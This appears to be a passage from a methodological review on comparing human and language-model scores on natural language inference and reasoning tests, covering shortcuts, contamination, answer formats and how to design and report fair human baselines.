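### Time to think and the chance to reread

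The HANS participants spent about nine seconds on each pair of sentences. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, may produce several pages about the same pair. Millière and Rathkopf compare answering without these steps to doing a maths problem in one's head, and answering with them to using pen and paper. They cite theoretical work which found that the kind of network behind most language models can't solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately.

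An experimental model called Huginn can process a sentence repeatedly before it answers, without writing anything. One test sentence is about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the "____" were too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model preferred "jars", and after more rounds it preferred "glow sticks". A researcher who tested it with only a few rounds would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

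Extra time therefore usually favors whoever gets it, although step-by-step reasoning lowered most models' accuracy on MNLI, as the previous section described. Researchers can't match time exactly, because seconds of human thought don't convert into words of model output, but they can test both sides under more than one limit. Suppose people score 76% in nine seconds and 90% with a minute and a bonus for accuracy, while a model scores 80% immediately and 92% after reasoning. The model leads by 16 points if its answers after reasoning are compared with people's nine-second answers, but by 4 points when both answer quickly and 2 when both answer slowly.

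People also lose accuracy if they can't look back at the text. Goldberg and colleagues gave 120 people short puzzles about who kissed, avoided or greeted whom. Half saw the statement and the question on one page and scored 85.2%. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared and scored 73.0%. GPT-4's 81% falls between the two human scores.

Goldberg and colleagues consider the second condition more natural, and conclude that earlier work had overestimated how well people understand such sentences. That is reasonable if the question is what people take in from a single reading. But a language model can draw on every word of the statement when it answers, so its position is closer to that of people who can reread. A fair NLI test would keep both sentences on the screen until the person has answered.

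### Choosing, explaining and reading off probabilities

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether the answer format matters more for weaker models, using 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For reasoning problems, they either had the model write its own answer or, in the easier format, compared the probabilities it assigned to a fixed set of answers. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was better or checked which one it assigned a higher probability.

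The harder formats generally produced lower scores, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested, but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. The same pattern appeared across ten stages of one model's training. A small model's low score may therefore be partly due to the format, so a graph of scores against model size can exaggerate how much the underlying ability grows.

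The grammar comparison builds on Hu and Levy's (2023) argument that asking a model about language is no substitute for measuring probabilities. A model may give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" and still fail when asked which sentence is better, because answering the question is an additional task. Hu and Levy found this with three prompts, in English and in Chinese.

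NLI has no equally direct measure. The probability that a hypothesis comes after its premise depends on how people write as well as on entailment. After "Two dogs are running through a field", a writer is more likely to continue with a sentence about a stick than with "There are animals outdoors", although only the second is entailed. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the three labels. This still requires the model to understand the question, but a person clicking one of three buttons has to understand it too, so the two tasks are a reasonable match.

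The people who score free-text answers can also make mistakes. When Goldberg and colleagues rechecked models' answers from an earlier study of the kissing puzzles, they judged that the original researchers had scored 25% of them too harshly or wrongly. If a comparison uses free-text answers, it is safest if the scorers don't know whether a person or a model wrote each one.

### People who saw the model's prompt

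*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) did more than most studies to give people and models the same test format. People read the same text that the models received, and both wrote answers in their own words. The text stayed on the screen while people typed. The study covered Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, with 25 models and at least 76 people per language.

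The items tested two inferences that people draw from sentences with "if". In a standard conditional, people often read "if" as "only if". In a biscuit conditional, such as "If you want biscuits, there are some on the sideboard", the second half is true whether or not the first half is. The table gives the share of answers that matched the researchers' target.

| | Standard | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
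| Situation | The lawn has not been mowed. | John is not hungry. |
| What Mary said | If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50. | If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. |
| Question | Did Paul get €50? | Is there pizza in the oven? |
| Target answer | no | yes |
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

On control items, where the situation settled the answer, people and models did about equally well. On the items in the table, most models applied one rule to both types. Eight treated every "if" as "only if", which gives the target answer for the lawn example but not the pizza example. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed strict logic. Morosi and colleagues conclude that the models handle literal meaning well but don't yet reason like people about what speakers imply.

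In strict logic, however, neither question has an answer, because Mary said nothing about what happens if Paul doesn't mow the lawn. An NLI test that follows strict logic would label the item neutral, but in this study only the conversational reading counts as correct.

The scoring makes the results harder to interpret. Morosi and colleagues coded people's answers as true, false or undetermined, but say they coded the models' answers only as true or false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 11% and 3% don't fit a two-way code, because it would have had to say that Paul did get the money and that there is no pizza, the opposite of what people say. More likely, it answered that nobody can tell, and the researchers counted this as wrong.

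The people and models were also selected differently. Morosi and colleagues recruited 364 people and analysed 313. They excluded anyone who reported a language disorder, speech therapy or being neurodivergent, or who got fewer than six of nine filler questions right. They did not apply a similar rule to the models. One of the 25 models was a small DistilBERT model built to answer questions by copying words out of a passage. It couldn't answer "yes" or "no" and scored zero on everything, which lowered the models' average.

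People and models saw the same text but may have interpreted the task differently. The question began "Based on what Mary says", which a person may take as ordinary conversation and a model may take as an exam question about logic. Morosi and colleagues didn't vary the instructions, so their results can't show whether a model was unable to draw the conversational inference or interpreted the question as excluding it. Asking both people and models what an ordinary listener would conclude would help to distinguish these explanations.

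### Test items in the training data

Researchers publish most diagnostic suites online, often with the answers. A model trained on web text may therefore have seen the items, which would favor it over people who are reading them for the first time. If a model remembers a share c of the answers and gets a share a of the other items right, its score is

a + c × (1 − a)

A model with a true accuracy of 80% that remembers a fifth of the answers would therefore score 84%.

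Lampinen checked for contamination in three ways, and they show what an outsider can and can't do:

- **Dates.** The developers collected Chinchilla's training data in 2020, before the test sentences came out. This is strong evidence, but it can't clear a current model on an old suite.
- **A canary string.** The makers of the collection that included the test put the same unusual string of characters in every file. If a model can complete the string, it has probably seen the files. Chinchilla showed no sign of having done so. But a model can pass this check if it has seen copies of the items without the string, and older suites have no string unless somebody has added one.
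- **A search of the training text.** Lampinen found no matches for the test sentences in Chinchilla's main web corpus. A looser search for any sentence of that shape found 181 matches. He read 50 of them, and most began with "The fact that the". Few people outside a company can run such a search.

For older NLI suites, the most practical check is to write new items to the same specification and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. People need to label both sets too, because the new items might be harder. The check requires many items. With 1,000 items in each set, a drop from 84% to 80% would be just outside the margin of error of about 3.4 points. With 100 in each, the margin would be about 11 points, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

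People may also have seen the items before, especially linguists, who might know FraCaS from their studies. Researchers can't search everything a person has read, so they have to ask. McCoy and colleagues did this when they chose linguists who hadn't heard of their project.

### Is wide training an unfair advantage?

Even without contamination, a model is trained on far more text than any person has read. Llama 2, one of the models Hu and Frank tested, was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A person reading 20,000 words a day would need roughly 200,000 years to read that much. One could object that no prompt can make a test fair after such unequal preparation.

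The reply is that a model's training is part of what is being compared, just as a person's education is, including the HANS linguists' study of syntax. Lampinen distinguishes language models from the small networks that cognitive scientists train on a single task. A small network needs no introduction to the test because it has learned only one thing to do with a sentence, whereas a language model needs one because it has learned from many kinds of text. On this view, examples in the prompt clear up a misunderstanding of the task without removing the advantage the model gets from its training, which is appropriate if the question is whether people or models draw the inferences more reliably.

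Contaminated items are different, because remembering an answer helps only with that item, while wide reading also helps with new ones.

The reply doesn't work if the question is how efficiently people and models learn. Lampinen leaves open whether a model could learn to handle nested sentences from as much language as a person hears. Retraining BERT on 500 labelled examples can't settle that either, because it limits only the task examples, and BERT has already learned from billions of words of other text. To answer the question, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on about as much language as a person hears, then give it and people the same diagnostic.

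## What does beating or missing the human score say about understanding?

Readers tend to draw one of two conclusions from a human score. If a model scores at least as well as people, it understands the sentences, and if it scores worse, it doesn't. Both conclusions rest on three premises:

1. The items measure the same ability in people and in the model.
2. No shortcut leads to the right answers.
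3. The phenomena on the test stand for those it leaves out.

"Understanding" here means getting an inference right because of what the sentences mean, in a way that carries over to new sentences.

Shortcuts mainly threaten the first conclusion, because they raise the model's score. The second has a weakness of its own, which is that people who understand a sentence perfectly well can still draw the wrong inference from it. Bayes' rule shows how much each problem matters:

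odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the model understands) / (chance of the result if it doesn't)

Suppose the odds are even beforehand. The chances of passing in this table are invented.

| Test | Passes if it understands | Passes if it doesn't | Chance it understands, after a pass | Chance it understands, after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut often works | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
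| No shortcut works | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| No shortcut works, but the items trip up those who understand | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

A pass is weak evidence of understanding if a shortcut often works, though a failure is still strong evidence against it. If those who understand also get the items wrong, a pass is strong evidence of understanding, but a failure is hard to interpret.

### Guessing the label without the premise

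A simple way to look for shortcuts is to hide the premise. Without it, nobody should do much better than always choosing the most common label, but two teams found that simple classifiers could. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a classifier that looks only at words and short word sequences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. The table gives accuracy on the sets that both teams tested.

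| Test set | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI matched | 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI mismatched | 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The cues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Words such as "nobody" and "never" often signalled a contradiction, and so did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because workers added a reason or purpose. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to SNLI's instructions, which include an example about two dogs running through a field. Workers seem to have copied two changes from it: the entailed hypothesis replaces "dogs" with "animals", and the neutral one adds "to catch a stick".

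Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On one of them it scored 86.6%, while the best published system that used both sentences scored 80.6%. A typical hypothesis in that dataset is "The judge was aware of the dismissing". Judges usually know what they are dismissing, so a reader could guess the answer without the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge of the world may be part of understanding language, though it isn't in the spirit of NLI. They find it harder to defend a model that has only learned statistical quirks of the dataset.

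These results show that a shortcut exists, but not how much a given model relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues tested three leading models of the time separately on the items their classifier got right and the items it got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the first group of SNLI items and 72.7% on the second. The drop suggests that the cues helped. But a model that used only those cues would have got nearly all of the second group wrong, so this one must have made considerable use of the premise. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Srikanth and Rudinger similarly concluded in 2022 that NLI models can do well without the premise but use it in practice.

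Dropping the items that the classifier gets right still leaves a flawed test. If researchers remove every contradiction containing "no", then "no" signals that the answer is one of the other two labels. Some of the dropped items are also good tests of meaning, since "animal" does follow from "dog".

The GLUE diagnostic does much better on this check, since classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses scored little above chance on it. A high score there can't come from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote those hypotheses. It could still come from a shortcut that uses both sentences, such as the word overlap that HANS was designed to expose, or from a cue peculiar to the diagnostic.

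If researchers write new items with a language model, classifiers may again be able to label them from the hypothesis alone. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, three models rewrote part of SNLI, and classifiers that saw only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy, well above the accuracy on the human-written original.

### Shortcuts in current models

The 2018 classifiers learned their cues from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Most current models answer from a prompt instead, so they might not have learned such cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* by deleting all the nouns from the items they gave to eight large language models. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a", and the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" becomes "The are sitting on a". Most of the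 meaning is gone, but "running" and "sitting" still suggest a contradiction.

They measured the share of above-chance performance that survives:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy with nouns − chance)

Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored 88.9% on intact MNLI items. Without the nouns, it kept 63% of its above-chance performance, so it still answered about 68% of the items correctly.

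| Model | Kept on MNLI | Kept on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% |

With the nouns removed, the models that answered directly kept far more of their performance on MNLI, where crowd workers wrote freely, than on ANLI, where they wrote to fool a model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little evidence that this was because the models had seen MNLI in training and recognised the items. In a training corpus similar to OLMo 3's, they found the premises of 72% of the first-round ANLI items but only 21% of the MNLI items, the opposite of what one would expect if the models were recognising MNLI. Models also coped no better without nouns on items whose premises were in the corpus.

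They then built 368 new items from text published after September 1, 2026, and kept only those on which volunteers agreed with the intended label. Some items followed MNLI's instructions, while others avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead removed small grammatical words, which carry many of the cues, the advantage reversed. Memorization can't explain this pattern, because the items were new.

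Shortcuts still work on MNLI for several recent models, so a score above the human one on that test is weak evidence of understanding. The models may still use meaning when they see whole sentences, since those that answered directly lost between 28% and 64% of their above-chance performance on MNLI when the nouns were removed. Researchers would also need human accuracy on the damaged items to show that models rely on such shortcuts more than people do. Earlier studies found only that people often considered such items difficult or impossible to label.

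Reasoning models may behave differently, since Grok 4.7 kept nearly the same share of its performance on both tests. But Grok is only one model, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task. They also had to use its plain accuracy, which can mislead. For example, when the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items. Measured by plain accuracy, it kept only 22% of its performance, compared with 49% after correcting for its preference for that answer.

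A more direct check is to score a model only on items where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. *JustLogic* (2025), a computer-generated test of deduction, did this after finding that the wording of a question often revealed whether the answer was "uncertain". A rule based on that wording alone could separate the uncertain items from the rest with 84.6% accuracy. If a model still outscores people on the items that such a rule gets wrong, the rule can't explain its lead on those items.

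### Answering from memory

Another shortcut is to judge whether the hypothesis is true and ignore whether it follows from the premise. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase of the premise with a random one, so that the premise almost never entailed the hypothesis. In one item, the new premise is that George Bush "resided in Texas" and the hypothesis is that he is a politician from Texas.

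The models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.9 to 2.2 times as often, depending on the model, when they had called the hypothesis true. A few of these answers may have been correct, because a manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail their hypothesis.

Memory sometimes had a large effect on scores. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on items where its memory pointed to the right label and 10.8 on items where it pointed to the wrong one. The gap narrowed when McKenna and colleagues replaced names with placeholders such as "location X", with scores of 67.1 and 18.8. The effect also varied by test and model. On an early Recognizing Textual Entailment set, PaLM scored 87.1 when memory pointed to the right label and 83.4 when it pointed to the wrong one.

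A follow-up, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024), points out that this bias comes from a model's general training, while the hypothesis-only cues come from the NLI dataset. Writing a new dataset can therefore remove the cues without removing the bias. For example, a model that has learned from its training that Google owns YouTube will still have that information when it is tested on new items.

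McKenna and colleagues conclude that language models rely on "unsatisfactory tools" for inference. They tested no human participants, so their results can't show whether people would do better on the same items. Studies of other inference tasks suggest that people have a similar weakness.

### People also judge by believability

People are more likely to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compared people with several models on three tasks, using new items to avoid contamination.

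The first was a simple form of NLI. Participants read "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are" and chose between "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". In the other version, seas were smaller than puddles, so the right answer was absurd. People and models were highly accurate on both versions, and believability had no statistically significant effect on either group. Items that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models.

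The format probably contributed to the models' good results. In the first version of the study, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), the models saw neither instructions nor the two choices, and Chinchilla's answers depended strongly on believability. A few worked examples brought its score close to perfect. Judged on the first result alone, Chinchilla would have seemed unable to draw the inference, when the problem was the format.

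The second task was to judge syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Believability affected the judgments of every model and of the people. The third was the Wason selection task, in which a typical rule is "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and participants choose which two to turn over to check the rule. The correct choice is D and 7, but people tend to choose D and 3. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance, and the large models generally did better than people.

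Lampinen and colleagues mention an earlier finding that even academic mathematicians get fewer than half of the abstract versions right. Mathematicians understand the word "if", so their mistakes must have another cause, perhaps that they match the cards to the words in the rule. A model that makes the same mistake may also understand "if", so the failure alone doesn't show whether it does.

Critics have argued that models aren't really reasoning if they use simple heuristics or do better with familiar content. Lampinen and colleagues reply that this assumes real reasoning ignores content, a standard by which people don't reason either. Their reply answers anyone who treats a single believability error as proof that a model isn't reasoning, but it doesn't show that people and models make the error for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that models may have copied human mistakes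 from their training text, or that models and people may both have learned that believable conclusions are usually right.

These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the comparison may no longer hold. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. Twelve did better when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted. The average gap was 10.8 points, but for the best models it was less than 2.

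The large gaps among the weaker models, which reached 46.9 points, may have little to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues counted syllogisms made of nonsense words as having unbelievable conclusions. As a result, 64 of the 82 syllogisms where logic and believability agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that called every syllogism invalid, regardless of its content, would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points.

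According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim and colleagues looked inside models for the cause and found in 2025 that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with their knowledge of the world. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence that believability also affects models' judgments of other kinds of logical argument.

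### Higher scores with a different pattern of errors

A model can beat people on average and still fail at things people can do. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) compared Google's PaLM 2 models with 139 people on all 64 forms of syllogism. Participants chose among eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". On the 27 forms that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time.

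People and models made some of the same mistakes. Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. The right answer, that some chemists are not artists, made up only 3% of human responses. The PaLM 2 models also tended to give confident wrong answers to the syllogisms that mislead people most.

On the other 37 forms, where the right answer is "nothing follows", the models were almost never right. Eisape and colleagues therefore left these forms out of most of their analysis. If they had included them, a model with 75% accuracy on the first 27 forms would have scored about 32% overall. People were also reluctant to say that nothing follows, but much less so. The models' lead thus depended on which syllogisms were counted, which is the risk in the third premise. The failure may also have been partly due to the prompt, because asking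 differently could get the models to give that answer.

Models and people can also have similar average scores but different abilities. Llama 2 models were about as accurate as people overall, but they had trouble with some forms that people find easy, such as "some A are B, all B are C". Error consistency, which measures whether two test-takers miss the same items, would detect such a difference.

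More recent models can resist a distraction that misleads people. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate how logical news comments were from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. Different groups read the same comments but were told different things about who wrote them, and one group was told nothing about the author.

| Who rated the comments | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
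|---|---|---|---|
| People told nothing about the writer | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People told that a human wrote them | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

(The 3.84 is an average over all the groups, which rated sound comments about equally.)

When people were told that a human had written the comments, the difference between their ratings of good and bad arguments shrank by about two thirds. The label hardly changed the models' ratings. A researcher who used only the "human" label would conclude that all three models judge arguments better than people do, while one who used no label would conclude the reverse. It is implausible that the label took away people's ability to understand the comments.

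### Can a model pass without knowing what the words refer to?

Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no test score could show that a model trained only on text understands language. They define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language, and text contains only the words. They imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. It might chat convincingly for a long time, but when a bear attacks one of the people, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

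NLI is especially open to this objection, because the task is only to judge how two sentences are related. For example, the system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* translates a syllogism into logical formulas and passes them to a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows. The prover can handle an argument about bakers and chemists without any information about what bakers do, so passing a test of syllogisms can't show that a system knows what a baker is.

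However, the objection is weaker for inferences that depend on the meanings of words. Recognizing that "the timing has not been considered" entails "the timing has not been set" requires knowledge of how setting a time relates to considering one. Many philosophers hold that such relations are part, though not necessarily all, of what words mean. A good score on varied and unfamiliar items is evidence that a model understands this part of meaning. It doesn't show that the model connects "baker" to actual bakers, which NLI tests are poorly suited to measure.

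Bender and Koller also limited their argument to systems that learn from text alone. Many current models learn from images too, so the argument doesn't rule out that they learn meaning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some differences between people and models may arise because language models don't handle objects and read language passively, while people use it to get things done. Whether this lack of experience prevents understanding depends on how much one takes understanding to require.

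### From one test to language in general

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, give three warnings about comparisons like these, the first of which is against generalising from one task. A person who does well on a grammar test probably has other language skills too, but that link may not hold for a model. They compare a good score to a correct clock reading, which can come from a working clock or a stopped one. They apply the same caution to failures, since missing the human score on one task doesn't predict failure on all others.

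A good score doesn't prove a general claim about understanding, but it can still be good evidence. If a clock is right at ten moments chosen at random, it almost certainly works. But test-makers don't choose phenomena at random. The GLUE diagnostic, for example, covers 33 that its designers found interesting. Success across many phenomena supports a broader claim than success on one, but these 33 still leave out much of what people do with language.

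Their second warning is against calling a model "human-like" without human data from the same task. The third is against double standards, such as asking people whether a single sentence is grammatical but testing which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. Other researchers had used comparisons between paired sentences to argue that models' grammar was close to perfect. When Leivada and colleagues used the same probabilities to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with a single cut-off, the best cut-off was only 60% accurate for one model and 58% for another.

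One could object that a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how rare its words are, so a single cut-off might fail even if a model had learned the grammar perfectly. Leivada and colleagues answer that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so needing a pair is a difference between models and people. Both points are sound, because comparing pairs tests whether a grammatical mistake affects the model at all, while judging single sentences tests whether the model can do what people do. Firestone's principle of adapting a task to people and to models supports comparing pairs to study competence, but it doesn't make the result comparable to a human score. NLI mostly avoids this problem, because both people and models can choose one of three labels.

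### The risk of claiming too little

Most warnings about NLI scores are about claiming too much for models. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Bowman argued that researchers also claim too little when they cite the failures of outdated models as if they applied to current ones, or present failures on deliberately difficult tests as typical. Researchers and governments who underestimate what models can do will be less prepared for the models' effects, including the harmful ones.

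This is a serious concern for NLI because many of its best-known results are old. BERT, which failed almost completely on parts of HANS, dates from 2018, and GPT-3.5, which scored 10.8, dates from the early 2020s. Neither result is evidence that a model released in late 2026 lacks understanding. The results for the best models in Poddar and colleagues' study show how quickly such evidence can go out of date.

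Exaggerating models' abilities also does harm, for example if a hospital relies on a model that misreads negation. Citing old failures is a poor way to prevent this, because the hospital learns nothing from them about the model it plans to use. Some weaknesses do persist in several recent models, as the results without nouns show. Repeating the test on the current model would show whether it has them too.

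### Different kinds of understanding

These arguments all treat understanding as something a model either has or lacks. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, suggest there may be several kinds. People have limited memories and rely on compact concepts and ideas about cause and effect. A model can store vast numbers of statistical associations, and might use them to solve problems that people solve in other ways or can't solve at all. On this view, it is more useful to ask which kind of understanding suits which problem than whether models have the human kind.

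A model can score higher than people but make different mistakes. Those differences matter a great deal if the aim is to learn whether models reason as people do, but little if the human score is only a target.

Success should count as understanding only if it carries over to new sentences. Without this requirement, any success could count as its own special kind of understanding, including a classifier's 67% on SNLI without the premises. That classifier would give "The pets are sitting on a couch" the same label whether the premise described dogs running through a field or dogs asleep on a sofa. A system that understood the premise and the hypothesis in any sense would have to label the two cases differently.

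## How should a fair baseline be designed and reported?

Published human baselines often lack the information readers need to judge them. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines for foundation models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure how people and models differ. Their review used a checklist they developed from earlier work on measurement and AI evaluation. Researchers can also use it to plan and report a baseline.

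### Where published baselines fall short

Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, trace misleading comparisons to four sources:

- Models can get items right by using shortcuts.
- Test sets mix easy and hard items, and the average depends on the mix.
- Leaderboards include only tasks that a program can score.
- People disagree about the right answer, but the test accepts only one.

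They recommend making comparisons fairer by balancing easy and hard items, replacing test items periodically, and training and paying annotators well. They also want researchers to report who the annotators were, how many labelled each item, and how their answers were combined into one score.

They also recommend having both people and models explain their answers. Explanations help identify careless answers and ambiguous items, but someone who has to justify every label will probably think harder than someone who only clicks. A human baseline with explanations is therefore a poor match for a model that gives only a label.

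Pay varied widely across the SuperGLUE tasks. Workers earned $23.75 an hour on the two diagnostics and four other tasks, but $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task. Nobody reported the pay for MultiRC, another reading task, on which people had an error rate of 18.2%. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that poor pay may explain some of the low human scores. This is a guess, because nobody paid different groups different rates for the same items, but readers can't consider it without knowing what people earned.

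Reporting has attracted less research than other parts of evaluation. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024, and only 24 of them dealt with how to report results. Many of the 22 recurring concerns it identified are missing from institutional research checklists.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends allowing for the differences between people and algorithms, giving both the same or closely matched trials, and following normal practice in psychology. In its case study, 134 people and an image network sorted objects into classes after seeing five examples of most classes but only one of a new class. The researchers used computer-generated nonsense objects so that people could not rely on experience, and showed blurred reminders so that the results would depend less on memory.

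On hard trials, the network scored 79.6% and people 71.9% on the classes with five examples, but on the class with one example the network scored 36.7% and people 70.4%. The study is a good example of how to match a task, but its margins of error look too small. On easy trials with five examples, the 95% interval for people runs from 94.3% to 94.8%, about what you would get by treating tens of thousands of answers as independent. If people's true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, sampling only 134 people would by itself give a margin of 0.8 points either way.

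### A reporting standard and how developers compare with it

The most detailed rules for reporting a human baseline come from a different field. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI developers should publish about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Their rules on baselines would suit NLI just as well:

| Topic | Minimum | For full credit |
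|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How they were recruited, and any likely bias |
| Results | Summary statistics | Margins of error, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | Incentives, time spent on a typical question, and any problems |
| If there is no human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the score | Details that support the reason, and the weaknesses of the alternative |

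Under this standard, the human score on SuperGLUE's diagnostic would not get full credit for results, because Wang and colleagues gave no margin of error. The standard covers only what developers disclose, so a badly designed baseline could get full credit if it is fully reported.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write the standard, applied it to reports that AI companies had published in spring 2025, before it existed. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they found that OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. The Gemini report gave no human scores. These reports are now old, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was already improving.

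Borrowing a published human score is risky even when the test has the same name, because the task may differ. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the Gemini results, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level on the other three. They note that the comparison was uneven on one of the six, a virology test, because the experts had to find every correct option while Gemini had to pick only one. This difference can have a large effect on scores. On slightly different sets of questions, o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one option and 44% when it had to find every correct one.

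### Designing a baseline for 300 items

Suppose a team has written a two-label NLI diagnostic that covers 20 phenomena with 15 items each, and wants to use it to compare a language model with people.

The team starts by writing the sentence it plans to publish, with blanks for the numbers. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "human-level" performance, which means scoring as well as people, from "human-like" performance, which means having similar errors, doubts and disagreements. This team wants to measure human-level performance, so it writes: "On these items, the model scored __% and native speakers who had practised the task averaged __%." Before collecting any data, it publicly registers the sentence and the size of the gap it would count as a real difference.

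That sentence largely determines who should take part. The team recruits 100 native speakers, 25 from each of four education levels, and excludes anyone who worked on the suite.

Three linguists set the gold labels, using written rules about world knowledge and about what a sentence merely suggests. They work separately and don't see the model's answers, and the team rewrites any item they disagree on. Unchecked labels can be a serious problem. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people about 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on topics such as irony and moral judgment, and people agreed with the published label only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People answered on sliders, so the figures might have been somewhat different if they had simply chosen between labels.

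Ten people then take a pilot version and point out anything confusing. Together they provide only about two answers per item, which is enough to find unclear instructions but not bad items. Their completion times also help the team set fair pay, as in the image study, where people earned about $15 an hour.

For the main test, people and the model get the same instructions and the same 20 practice items with answers. The team states any unavoidable difference next to the scores. For example, *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a test of Romanian grammar, warns that its human and model scores are not directly comparable, partly because people used a custom-built interface.

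### Screening people and collecting answers

The team also fixes its exclusion rule in advance. Each person gets ten easy checks, and the team excludes anyone who gets two or more wrong. As calculated earlier for the HANS checks, this rule removes about 2% of attentive people and 99% of those who guess throughout.

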